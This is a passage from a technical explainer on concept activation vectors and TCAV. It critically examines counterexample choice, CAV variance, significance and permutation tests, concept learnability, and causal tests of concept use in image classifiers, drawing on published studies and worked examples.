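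An explanation also has to be short enough for people to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each participant looked at ten pictures. Three groups received concept-based explanations and marked which concepts were present in each picture, from a list of 8, 16 or 32 depending on the group. A program used their answers to calculate scores for four possible scene classes, and they then guessed which class the network had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

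| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Network's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept-based explanations, the last column shows how often the participant's answers gave the highest score to the class the network predicted. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the correct concept labels led to the network's prediction, so a participant who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The errors therefore came from participants missing concepts or marking ones that were not there.

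The advantage over example pictures was small, and results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points. If the four groups were about equal in size, chance could easily produce a difference of 4.8 points. The fall in recognition from 71.7% to 56.8% is better supported.

When participants chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, knowing how often each was correct, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, mainly because of these preferences. They did not test how well people used longer explanations, and an engineer investigating a serious failure might accept a longer one.

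They contrast their limit with the 1,197 concepts in network dissection, but those are candidates, and a reader sees only one label per unit. An investigator can search a long list of concepts and present a short explanation, but she should report how long the list was. Otherwise, a reader who sees only the eight best matches cannot judge how many of them might be accidental.

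## Random counterexamples and the significance test

The counterexamples for a CAV are usually random images. The CAV then also captures any other property that sets the concept images apart from the random ones, such as outdoor scenery, and this can change the TCAV score.

In a toy example, a layer has two axes, one for stripes and one for outdoor scenes. All the striped pictures show outdoor scenes, so their average activation is (1, 1). The class score rises by 1 for each unit on the outdoor axis, and stripes don't affect it. The table shows the result for three sets of counterexamples without stripes. Each CAV is a difference of means, scaled to length 1.

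| Counterexamples | Their average | "Striped" CAV | Derivative of the class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, all indoors | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |
| Random images, half outdoors | (0, 0.5) | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.45 |
| Outdoor images | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

In the first two rows, the derivative is positive for every picture, so stripes get a TCAV score of 1.0 even though the model ignores them. In the third row, "outdoors" cancels out and the derivative is zero. Schnoor and colleagues note that TCAV treats a zero derivative like a negative one, so the score would be 0. With real images, small errors in the CAV would make the derivative positive or negative.

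More generally, if a share *p* of the striped pictures and a share *q* of the counterexamples show outdoor scenes, the difference of means is (1, *p* − *q*). The TCAV score for stripes is 1 when *p* > *q* and 0 when *p* < *q*, so even a small difference, such as 60% against 50%, gives a score of 1.0.

Someone could therefore create or hide an apparent influence just by choosing the counterexamples. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) describe this dependence as a vulnerability that earlier work largely overlooked, and demonstrate it with an attack.

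The obvious remedy is to use counterexamples that match the concept images in everything except the concept. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) nearly does this with artificial pictures. For the concept "dog", it contrasts 100 scenes with a dog pasted in and 100 without a pasted object. The background should then mostly cancel out, although the CAV may still partly represent "pasted object" instead of "dog". With ordinary photographs, the investigator has to guess which properties to match.

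### Skin lesions with and without the concept

Nicolson and colleagues faced this choice with their ResNet-50, which separated melanomas from other skin lesions with an AUC of 0.91. They took medical concepts from a collection in which experts had marked features such as streaks and vascular structures as regular, irregular or absent. They also labelled three possible confounders themselves: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. These carry no information about the lesion, but a network might still have learned to rely on them.

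Nicolson and colleagues used 70 images for each concept and trained 30 CAVs, each against a different set of random counterexamples. The classifiers for the medical concepts reached only 50–65% accuracy, where chance is 50%. When they used images marked "absent" as counterexamples instead, accuracy rose to 60–75%. For the confounders it was 80–90%, which they attribute to the simplicity of those concepts.

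One reason for the low accuracy with random images may be that some of them contain the concept. If a share *c* of them do, even a perfect detector would appear to make mistakes:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − c/2

If 30% of the random lesions had regular streaks, the ceiling for "regular streaks" would be 85%. A ceiling of 65% would require 70% of the random lesions to have them, so their presence can probably explain only part of the problem.

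The TCAV scores looked similar with both kinds of counterexample. Irregular features tended to have high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. From these scores alone, an investigator could easily have concluded that the network worked somewhat like a doctor.

Nicolson and colleagues then compared the CAVs with each other. With "absent" counterexamples, the CAVs for concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random counterexamples. They suspect the pattern arose because the opposite concepts had the same counterexamples. They concluded that these CAVs did not represent their labels, and that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful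 TCAV scores.

Treating each direction as a difference of means shows why sharing counterexamples has this effect. The two directions would be μ(regular) − μ(absent) and μ(irregular) − μ(absent), so both would include the change from no vascular structures to some. If the three means were equally far apart, the directions would be 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. Random counterexamples include lesions with the opposite feature, which pushes the two directions apart.

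We should therefore expect some similarity between opposites when using "absent" counterexamples, and this does not by itself make the CAVs worthless. But it does change what they test, because a high score for "irregular vascular structures" could mean that vascular structures of any kind raise the melanoma score. To test irregularity, the investigator would have to contrast irregular structures with regular ones, as in a relative CAV. Nicolson and colleagues still had good reason to distrust the scores, because the accuracies were 60–75%.

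They based the experiment on *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023) but could not tell from that paper which counterexamples it had used. Without that information, a reader cannot know whether "irregular" is meant in contrast to "regular" or to "absent".

### How fast a CAV settles down

Even if the investigator always draws counterexamples from the same pool, each draw gives a slightly different CAV. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau work out how quickly these differences shrink. Their main theorem covers CAVs from logistic regression, a common linear classifier, with a penalty on large weights. If v_N is the CAV from *N* random images and v_∞ is the direction it approaches as *N* grows, then:

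√N × (v_N − v_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and a fixed covariance

The CAV's variance, summed over its entries, therefore falls as 1/N. With ten times as many random images, the variance falls to a tenth and the typical error to about a third.

The theorem treats the concept images as fixed, while the number of independent random images grows without limit. It also needs four conditions:

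- The random images' activations surround the average of the concept images on every side.
- The classifier's constant term falls at a rate that offsets the growing imbalance between the two sets.
- The CAV approaches a fixed limit.
- Extremely large activations are rare enough.

Another technical condition keeps rare, extreme CAVs from dominating the variance. Wenkmann and Garreau consider these conditions mild and report checking them on their data. They call the third one their central assumption. Because of it, the theorem shows how fast a CAV converges if it does, but doesn't prove that it converges.

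The limit also depends on the pool of random images. In the stripes example, adding indoor images would make the investigator more certain of the direction (0.71, 0.71) but would never bring her closer to (1, 0).

When the CAV is a difference of means, its variance is the total variance of the pool's activations divided by *N*, for any *N*.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the 1/N rule on images, text and tables of personal data, with *N* between 10 and 300. They fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the measured variance, where *b* is the part of the variance that does not shrink as *N* grows. The table gives the values of these curves for one layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over stripes, zigzags and dots.

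| Method | Variance with 10 random images | Variance with 300 random images | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

A pure 1/N rule would give a 30-fold reduction. The difference of means comes fairly close, but the support vector machine hardly follows the rule in this range. Wenkmann and Garreau's statement that all the methods follow roughly 1/N therefore somewhat overstates the fit for the support vector machine. They prove a similar theorem for the support vector machine, so the rule may only become visible with many more images. Randomness in training the classifier may also add variance that more images do not remove.

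### Why the score can stay unstable

A more stable CAV does not always give a more stable TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score often fell at first and then levelled off. With support vector machines, the fitted curves level off at a standard deviation of about 0.06 for the three textures in that ResNet-50 layer. For the concept "female" in a small network that predicts people's income, they level off at about 0.27, so two runs of the same analysis could easily give 0.7 and 0.4.

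They attribute this to pictures whose derivative is near zero, because a tiny error in the CAV can flip its sign. If the derivative would be exactly zero with the limiting CAV, its sign remains about equally likely to be positive or negative however large *N* becomes.

These sign changes do not average out over a class, because all the pictures share one CAV. If 20 of 100 zebra pictures were borderline and their signs changed independently, the TCAV score would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the 20 signs all changed together, the score would take one of two values 0.2 apart, and its standard deviation would be 0.1.

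Wenkmann and Garreau support this explanation with an informal argument and measurements, not a theorem. If a picture's derivative is close to zero but not exactly zero, its sign should eventually settle, but this may take a very large number of random images. Schnoor and colleagues model the errors in a derivative as normally distributed. Under this model, if the true derivative is 1% of the noise from a single random image, a CAV has a 54% chance of getting the sign right with 100 random images and 84% with 10,000.

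### More runs or more images per run

An investigator with a limited supply of random images can use them all for one CAV or divide them among several. If she needs the CAV itself, for example to correct a bias in the network, Wenkmann and Garreau advise computing it as a difference of means with as many images as possible. If she needs a TCAV score, they recommend several runs with a modest number of images each. The variance of the average score over *s* independent runs falls as 1/*s*.

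Schnoor and colleagues dispute this second piece of advice. Each run has fewer images, so its CAV is less accurate, which moves the average score towards 0.5. Suppose the investigator has 1,000 random images, and one zebra picture's true derivative is two standard errors above zero for a CAV made from all of them. This CAV would give the picture a positive sign 98% of the time. If she divided the images among ten CAVs, each would have a standard error about three times as large and would give a positive sign only 74% of the time, so the picture's average contribution to the TCAV score would fall from 0.98 to 0.74.

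Dividing the images among several CAVs steadies the score for a picture on which the concept has no true influence. One CAV would contribute 0 or 1 at random, while ten would contribute about 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16. So Wenkmann and Garreau are right that several runs make the score more repeatable, but some of that stability comes from making real influences look weaker.

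Schnoor and colleagues propose using all the images for one CAV and dividing each picture's derivative by its estimated standard error. A smooth curve converts the result into the probability that the true derivative is positive, which is 0.98 for a derivative two standard errors above zero. This seems better than either alternative because it keeps the information from all the images without an all-or-nothing vote. However, the probabilities depend on a good estimate of the standard error, and they assume normal errors and no prior expectation about the sign.

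### What the t-test measures

Repeated runs also provide the data for TCAV's significance test. Kim and colleagues introduced the test because even a random set of pictures produces a CAV, and a CAV like that could still get a high score. They train the CAV many times, typically 500, with new random images each time. A t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)

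The further *t* is from zero, the less likely an average this far from 0.5 would be if the true average were 0.5. Kim and colleagues halve the significance threshold to account for multiple tests and report only results that pass.

Suppose the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The last column below uses the common 5% threshold without halving it.

| Runs | t | Needed for significance at 5% |
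|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 2.26 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 500 | 4.47 | 1.96 |

The score is 0.52 in every row, which means almost no consistent influence, yet with 500 runs the result is highly significant. The investigator chooses the number of runs, so a significant result is of little use unless she also reports the score.

A second problem is that the concept images stay the same in every run. The spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on the random images, but not how much it would change with other pictures of stripes. For a difference of means from *M* concept images and *N* random ones, the full variance is:

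variance of the CAV = (variance of concept images / M) + (variance of random images / N)

With 50 concept images, 500 random ones and equal variance in both sets, the concept images account for 91% of the CAV's total variance. Repeated runs with the same concept images capture only the other 9%. Wenkmann and Garreau found that CAVs became more stable as they used more concept images, but they warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

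Keeping the concept images fixed also makes it easy for a meaningless concept to pass the significance test. Suppose someone picks 50 random pictures and calls them a concept. Because the pictures happen to have something in common, their average TCAV score will rarely be exactly 0.5. Say this average has a standard deviation of 0.15 across random concepts, and the score for any one concept has a standard deviation of 0.13 across sets of counterexamples. If both distributions are normal, about 93% of these meaningless concepts would pass the test by Kim and colleagues with 500 runs and a threshold of 2.5%.

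Later versions of the test compare the concept's scores with scores from CAVs that contrast one random set with another. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes a t-test of this kind, and Nicolson and colleagues do much the same with 30 CAVs per concept and a threshold of 1%. This helps if the scores from random CAVs do not average exactly 0.5. But the test still compares averages, so it becomes easier to pass as the number of runs grows. With the same invented figures, it would find about 45% of the meaningless concepts significant with 30 runs and about 85% with 500.

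A failed test is also hard to interpret. In the melanoma network, the scores for rulers, dark corners and dark borders were often not significant at first. When Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the CAVs' training images, the CAVs became more accurate and the scores became significant in more layers. The network had not changed, so the earlier results did not show that it ignored these features.

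### Shuffling the labels

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replace the t-test with a permutation test. They shuffle the concept labels among the example images, train a CAV on the shuffled labels and calculate its score. They repeat this 500 times and compare the real score with the shuffled ones:

p = share of shuffled CAVs whose score is at least as far from 0.5 as the real one

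A small *p* means that meaningless labels rarely produce a score as extreme as the real one. Suppose that shuffled scores follow a normal distribution around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 84% of them would then be at least as far from 0.5 as a real score of 0.52, so *p* would be 0.84. More shuffles would make the estimate of *p* more precise, but they would not make a weak score significant.

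Pfau and colleagues compared the two approaches on GoogLeNet. They tested colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark", two pairings that seemed unrelated, and counted every significant result as a false positive. Their method, RCAV, also uses a different score. It moves the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and records whether the class probability rises, whereas TCAV uses the derivative. The table shows the false-positive rates before and after correcting for multiple tests.

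| | Colours for "apron", before | After | Textures for "great white shark", before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV with its t-test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RCAV with a permutation test | 5% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

They tried different combinations of test and score on the shark example, without the correction, to separate the effects of the two. The third test in the table below compares the CAV with random directions.

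| Test | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The new score made little difference when used with the t-test. Replacing only the t-test is not enough to reach the 0% in the first table either, because the original TCAV score still had a rate of 60% with the permutation test. Pfau and colleagues explain that the scores of shuffled CAVs do not follow a normal distribution and that the t-test underestimates how much they vary.

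The experiment covers only two classes in one network. The percentages fit 20 colour tests and 15 texture tests, probably four colours and three textures in each of five layers. Even if these 35 tests were independent, a method with an 8% false-positive rate would have about a 5% chance of producing no false positives.

A bigger weakness is that nobody knows whether the results were false. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose pairs that were as unlikely as possible to have a real connection. But aprons come in typical colours, and the texture of skin or water could help a network recognise a shark. An untrained network would give a known answer, as they point out, but its CAVs are often less accurate, so the result might not apply to trained networks.

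Their stricter test could also miss real influences. When they repeated two experiments from the original TCAV paper, some of the significant results were no longer significant in some layers. They could not say which method was right, because the true influence of a concept such as "zigzag" on "zebra" is unknown.

Later experiments suggest that the t-test does not pass every concept. When Nicolson and colleagues tested stripes on the wrong side of their generated pictures, the result was often not significant, as one would hope. The non-significant results for the melanoma confounders also show that concepts can fail. However, these experiments did not aim to measure a false-positive rate, and they used 30 runs and a stricter threshold. The 100% that Pfau and colleagues found is therefore a strong warning about the original test, but not a reliable estimate of how often TCAV results are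 wrong in general.

The permutation test can only check whether the labels carry some information that affects the class score. In the example with two axes, shuffling the labels between striped outdoor pictures and plain indoor ones would break their link with outdoor scenes as well as with stripes. The real CAV would therefore differ clearly from the shuffled ones, and the test would report that stripes significantly influence a model that ignores them. Outdoor counterexamples would reveal the mistake, but the investigator would first have to notice that all her striped pictures show outdoor scenes.

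## Learnability: when the concept is harder to predict than the class

Stripes and outdoor scenes are usually easy to detect from a network's activations, but many other concepts are harder. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the concepts in an explanation are often harder to predict than the class they are meant to explain, which they see as a reason to doubt the explanation.

A concept's *learnability* is how well a simple classifier can predict it from a network's activations. Comparing two concepts' learnability takes some care because one may be far more common than the other.

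### Normalised average precision

A concept classifier gives every picture a score, which ranks the pictures. Above any cut-off in this ranking, *precision* is the share of pictures that really contain the concept. It depends on the true positive rate (TPR), the share of concept pictures above the cut-off, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of other pictures above it. It also depends on the concept's base rate *p*:

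precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

*Average precision* (AP) is the mean of the precision values calculated at the rank of each picture with the concept. It is 100% if every picture with the concept ranks above every picture without it.

Suppose a dog classifier finds half of the dog pictures and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. In Pascal, where 12% of the pictures contain dogs, its precision is 87%. In ADE20k, where 0.5% of the pictures contain dogs, its precision is 20%, although its error rates are the same.

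Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai describe this problem in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, using a photo collection with 4,528 people and 244 cows. One detector had an average precision of 0.41 for people and 0.21 for cows. When they calculated precision as if every category had the same number of examples, cows scored higher, at 0.31 compared with 0.21 for people. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues adapted the correction to classifiers that label whole images. When they applied it to the results of a 2012 competition, "person" fell from second to 13th among the 20 categories.

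Normalised average precision replaces *p* with the same value for everything being compared. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 1/365 to compare concepts with scenes and 1/200 to compare bird attributes with species. With a base rate of 1/365, the dog classifier's precision would be 12%. A random ranking has equal true and false positive rates, so its score is about equal to the base rate, which is 0.27% in the scene comparison and 0.5% in the bird comparison.

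### The measurements

For the scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each concept on the last layer before the output of a ResNet-18. They compared these classifiers with a scene classifier's predictions of its 365 classes. For the birds, they compared 112 attributes with the 200 species that a concept bottleneck model predicts.

| | Median normalised AP | Roughly equivalent AUC |
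|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts | 7.6% | 0.89 |
| Places365 scenes | 37.5% | 0.97 |
| Bird attributes | 2.3% | 0.77 |
| Bird species | 65.9% | 0.99 |

The conversion in the last column assumes that scores for pictures with and without the concept follow normal curves of equal width. A concept can be detectable even when its normalised AP is low. At a base rate of 1/365, false positives can outnumber correct detections even if the classifier wrongly flags only a small share of the pictures without the concept. The classifier for a typical Broden concept would still rank a picture with the concept above one without it about 89% of the time.

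A class might still be explained by the few concepts that are easier to predict than it is. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues used interpretable basis decomposition, a method that splits a prediction into contributions from concept directions and a remainder. They looked at the five most important concepts for each of ten random scenes. This is the result for "bathroom":

| | Normalised AP |
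|---|---|
| Bathroom (the class) | 43.3% |
| Toilet | 39.9% |
| Shower | 18.8% |
| Countertop | 12.6% |
| Bathtub | 11.1% |
| Screen door | 9.6% |

All five concepts for "kitchen" were also harder to predict than the class, as were 36 of the 50 concepts across the ten scenes. The concepts that were easier to predict than the class were sometimes odd. For "art gallery", the only one was "binder", at 42.6%, while "painting" scored 10.5% and "sculpture" 0.7%.

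### From hard concepts to doubtful explanations

Step by step, the argument is:

1. Explaining "bathroom" by toilets and showers implies that the network first detects these objects and then uses them to recognise a bathroom.
2. If it does, toilets and showers should be at least as easy to predict as bathrooms.
3. They are harder to predict.
4. The explanation is therefore doubtful.

An explanation that lists objects can be read to mean only that those objects tend to accompany the answer "bathroom", or also that the network detects them before it answers. An engineer who wants to know why the network mistook a kitchen for a bathroom needs the second reading, so adopting that reading is reasonable for diagnosis.

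The second step is the weakest, because many unreliable cues can add up to a reliable answer. Suppose a detector recognizes a bird attribute with a typical AUC of 0.77, and the attribute occurs in every bird of one species and half of all other birds. When we compare a bird of that species with a random other bird, half the time both have the attribute and the detector does no better than chance. Its AUC for identifying the species is therefore 0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.64.

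If a network has *n* independent cues of this quality, and their scores are roughly normal, then:

combined AUC = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC of one cue))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an AUC of 0.64, Φ⁻¹ gives 0.36. Combining nine such cues multiplies this by three, to 1.08, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.86. About 40 such cues would reach the 0.99 of a typical species. Real attributes overlap, since the colours of a bird's wings and back often match, so a network would need more of them. Even so, a class can easily be more predictable than any single attribute the network uses to recognise it.

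The comparison in the third step is also not entirely fair. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a classifier for every concept with more than ten pictures in ADE20k, whereas the scene classifier had thousands of training pictures per class. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that concept classifiers kept getting more accurate as the number of concept pictures increased from 10 to 250. If Ramaswamy and colleagues held back a fifth of the pictures for testing, as in their other experiments, a concept with 11 pictures would have only about two in the test set, so some of the surprisingly high scores may also be due to chance.

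Labelling errors can lower a concept's score considerably. ADE20k has the labels "counter" and "work surface" as well as "countertop", so a good countertop classifier will probably accept many pictures that count as mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the pictures without the label "countertop" do show one. The normalised AP of a perfect detector would then be:

1 / (1 + 364 × 0.01) ≈ 22%

That is half the score for "bathroom". Scene labels also contain errors, but each picture has only one scene label, while a person labelling objects can easily overlook a few.

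One could also object that the concept classifiers used activations from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, not from the scene classifier under study. This probably matters little for the scenes, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they used a network trained on Places365.

Both networks average each unit's activations over the whole picture before the layer that the classifiers used. A ResNet-18 with the usual picture size averages over 49 locations, so a cup that activates a unit at only one location raises the average by 1/49 of that activation. The classifier may therefore miss the cup even if an earlier layer detects it clearly. Averaging does no obvious harm for larger objects. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested 148 objects that cover at least 1% of the picture, and averaging over locations raised the mean accuracy from 82.9% to 84.8%.

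A lack of examples is a less convincing explanation for the bird results. Each of the 112 attributes is typical of at least ten species, so attributes generally have more pictures than species do, yet the gap is larger than for scenes. However, the attribute classifiers used general ImageNet features, while the species predictions came from a model trained on birds. That model also predicts the attributes, so its attribute scores would have made a better comparison.

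Ramaswamy and colleagues go too far in calling learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation and recommending only concepts that are more learnable than the class. The learnability measurements do not show that the network fails to use the harder concepts. In their own examples, the rule would remove all of the top five concepts for "bathroom" and "kitchen", and all but "binder" for "art gallery". The measurements still give an investigator good reason to check a concept like "screen door" before blaming it for an error.

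### The bias towards easy concepts

An investigator can also make the opposite mistake of giving too much weight to a concept because it is easy to detect. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied this with small networks that read strings of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to report the value of one digit, which is easy, and whether four other digits contained an odd number of ones, which is hard. The networks learned both tasks and made no errors on new strings.

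They then measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the output could be predicted from each property alone. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) later reported the figures as over 50% for the easy property and around 5% for the hard one. Yet the network used both properties in the same way, each to produce one of its two answers.

Part of the difference came from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues taught a network the hard property first, the gap narrowed. A network can also compute a hard property in several ways, which leave different patterns in the activations. When they taught the hard property first and counted all of these patterns, the gap disappeared. A property present in 10% of the training strings also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

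This affects how accurately an investigator can find a concept's direction. Suppose a property is present in half of all inputs and accounts for a share *s* of the variance, and she computes a CAV as a difference of means from *M* examples with the property and *M* without. The typical cosine between her CAV and the true direction is then roughly:

cosine ≈ √( 2sM / (2sM + 1 − s) )

With 30 examples of each kind, the CAV would be about 7 degrees off for an easy property with 50% of the variance and 29 degrees off for a hard one with 5%. If both properties are in the same layer, about half of the squared error in the hard property's CAV would come from chance differences in the easy property between the two sets of examples. The hard property's CAV would therefore partly measure the easy property.

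The problem is worse when the easy property occurs more often with the concept than without it. Lampinen and colleagues trained further classifiers on their networks' activations, using a label that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A classifier for "horse" may similarly learn to detect grass.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by placing the objects from their test pictures on random backgrounds. The average accuracy of the ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%, where chance is 50%. On the original pictures, only about 16% of the positive evidence for an object came from the area it covered. For "building", the classifier often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because they show whether there is sky. The pasted pictures look unnatural, which may explain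 some of the drop in accuracy. But the accuracy of classifiers trained to match the objects' outlines fell only from 63% to 59%, so the change of background probably accounts for most of the ordinary classifiers' drop.

Artefacts are often among the easiest features to detect. In the melanoma network that Nicolson and colleagues studied, classifiers recognised rulers and dark corners more accurately than the medical concepts. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 directions from a ResNet-50 and measured how early in the network a linear classifier could read each one. Watermarks, sky and blurred backgrounds were among the simplest, while ears, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

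They also found that simple features tended to contribute more to the network's class scores. This tendency was absent after the first pass through the training data but clear by the end of training. An investigator who finds a strong watermark direction may therefore have found something the network relies on. But the method for extracting the directions is designed to reproduce the activations as closely as possible, which favours high-variance directions. Lampinen and colleagues warn of this bias in sparse autoencoders. It could mean that the 10,000 features left out some complex but important ones.

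The bias has no simple correction because it varies between networks. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of image network to report an object's colour, texture and shape. For both kinds, colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest. Colour dominated the activations in the plain convolutional networks, but shape dominated in the ResNets. When the pictures contained three objects and the task changed, both kinds favoured colour and texture over shape.

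### What the accuracy allows an investigator to say

If a classifier for "screen door" does little better than chance, it has failed to learn the concept from this layer with these examples. The investigator should not trust a TCAV score based on that classifier's direction. She also cannot conclude that the network ignores screen doors, because more examples, cleaner labels or a different layer might give a better classifier. If accuracy is still rising as she adds pictures, a shortage of examples is the more likely explanation.

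A more flexible classifier might succeed where a linear one fails, because the network can encode a concept nonlinearly. The classifier might also compute the concept from other information in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends using simple classifiers where possible and comparing them with classifiers trained on random representations. It also suggests measuring how easily a property can be extracted, taking into account the classifier's complexity as well as its accuracy.

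The comparison with a random network matters because high accuracy may not result from training. In the experiment with zeros and ones, a linear classifier could identify the easy digit with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network. If a trained and an untrained network give the same accuracy for "red", the investigator learns that the network's calculations preserve information about colour, but learns little about what the network learned.

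If the classifier's accuracy is high, and well above its accuracy on an untrained network's activations, she can say that the trained network encodes something that correlates with the label in her pictures. Testing the classifier on pictures of horses indoors or on a beach would help show whether that something is the horse. But as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, a classifier can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the output, so higher accuracy for rulers than for streaks isn't evidence that a melanoma network relies more on rulers.

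## Testing whether the model uses the concept

To find out whether a network uses a concept, an investigator has to change something and see how the output changes. She can train a network so that she knows what it relies on, then check whether the explanation matches. She can also edit the concept into or out of a picture, or change the network's activations. She wants to measure what Goyal and colleagues call the causal concept effect, which is the average difference in output with and without the concept when everything else is the same.

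### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks that could classify a picture by its content or by a caption written into it. The pictures showed zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. With no noise, the caption always named the right class, so a network could succeed using the caption alone. At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word such as "rabbit".

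Testing each network on pictures without captions showed what it relied on. Accuracy for cabs was high at every level of caption noise, which is a little surprising, since some networks could have relied on the captions alone. For cucumbers, accuracy rose with the noise, so the networks trained with reliable captions had evidently relied on them more.

Kim and colleagues then made one CAV from pictures of the class and another from captions with all the other pixels shuffled. The TCAV scores followed the accuracies. The picture concept scored high for cabs in all four networks, and its score for cucumbers rose with the noise.

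This is good evidence that TCAV can separate a strong influence from a weak one, although the reference is only approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify from the picture alone, but not that it ignores a caption when there is one. A picture of a cab captioned "cucumber" would test that. The picture concept was also easy, because it came from pictures of the class itself.

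Fifty people recruited online saw heatmaps for two of the noise levels, 0% and 100%, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings gave the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. However, they did not interpret TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that people would have done better with TCAV.

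### Editing the picture

Pfau and colleagues built two benchmarks in which they could edit the concept in each test picture. One uses small pictures of clothing, with the surface of each garment replaced by a texture. In the training set, all T-shirts had spirals and all other shirts had zigzags. The researchers then blended the spirals on new T-shirts 10% of the way towards zigzags and recorded how much the model's prediction changed.

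In the other benchmark, a network has to recognise cancer in slides of lymph node tissue. Pfau and colleagues raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue, which gave the network a shortcut like one that a difference between scanners might create. They then changed the contrast of test slides by 3%, which people can barely see, and again recorded how the prediction changed.

The edits give a true effect for each picture, and a good method should rank the pictures in the same order. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree:

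τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in the opposite order)

On the slides, their own method, RCAV, had a τ of 0.85. TCAV had a τ of −0.09, no better than chance.

For a picture with activations *a*, RCAV's score is the change in the class's probability *P* after a fixed step α along the CAV:

s = P(a + αv) − P(a)

TCAV uses the derivative, which describes only an infinitely small step. Suppose the output is max(0, x − 3), where *x* is how far a picture lies along the CAV. For a picture at x = 2, the derivative is zero, but a step of 5 raises the output by 4. The derivative can also overstate the effect of a step. If the output is min(x, 3), a picture at x = 2.9 has a derivative of 1, but the same step adds only 0.1.

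Pfau and colleagues suggest that this is why TCAV failed, but their appendix gives some reason for doubt. The τ values come from one early layer. In three later layers, TCAV put 68–70% of pairs in the right order, compared with 83–91% for RCAV. With a step of 0.1, a hundredth of its usual size, RCAV still ordered 81% of pairs correctly, down from 94%. Between those two step sizes, the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the step, so the output was close to linear on average and a derivative should have captured much of the effect.

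The choice of output may matter more than the size of the step. RCAV measures the class's probability, as the reference does, while TCAV normally uses the raw class score. With two classes, a small change in the difference between their raw scores has this effect on a class's probability *p*:

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × change in the score difference

The factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, so two slides with the same derivative could differ 25-fold in their true effect. A fairer comparison would have used the derivative of the probability.

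RCAV ordered only 64% of the clothing pairs correctly, compared with over 90% of the slide pairs. TCAV ordered 53% of the clothing pairs correctly, again close to chance. RCAV found the effect of texture in only two layers. To find out why, Pfau and colleagues compared each picture's activations before and after the edit. If a concept corresponds to one direction, these differences should all point the same way. The best single direction reproduced only 24–44% of the differences for textures, depending on the layer, and 37–84% for contrast. Adding zigzags apparently changes the activations differently for different garments, which no single CAV can represent. This can't be the whole explanation, because RCAV still ordered 89% of the slide pairs correctly in the layer where the best direction reproduced only 37% of the differences for contrast.

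### Switching units off

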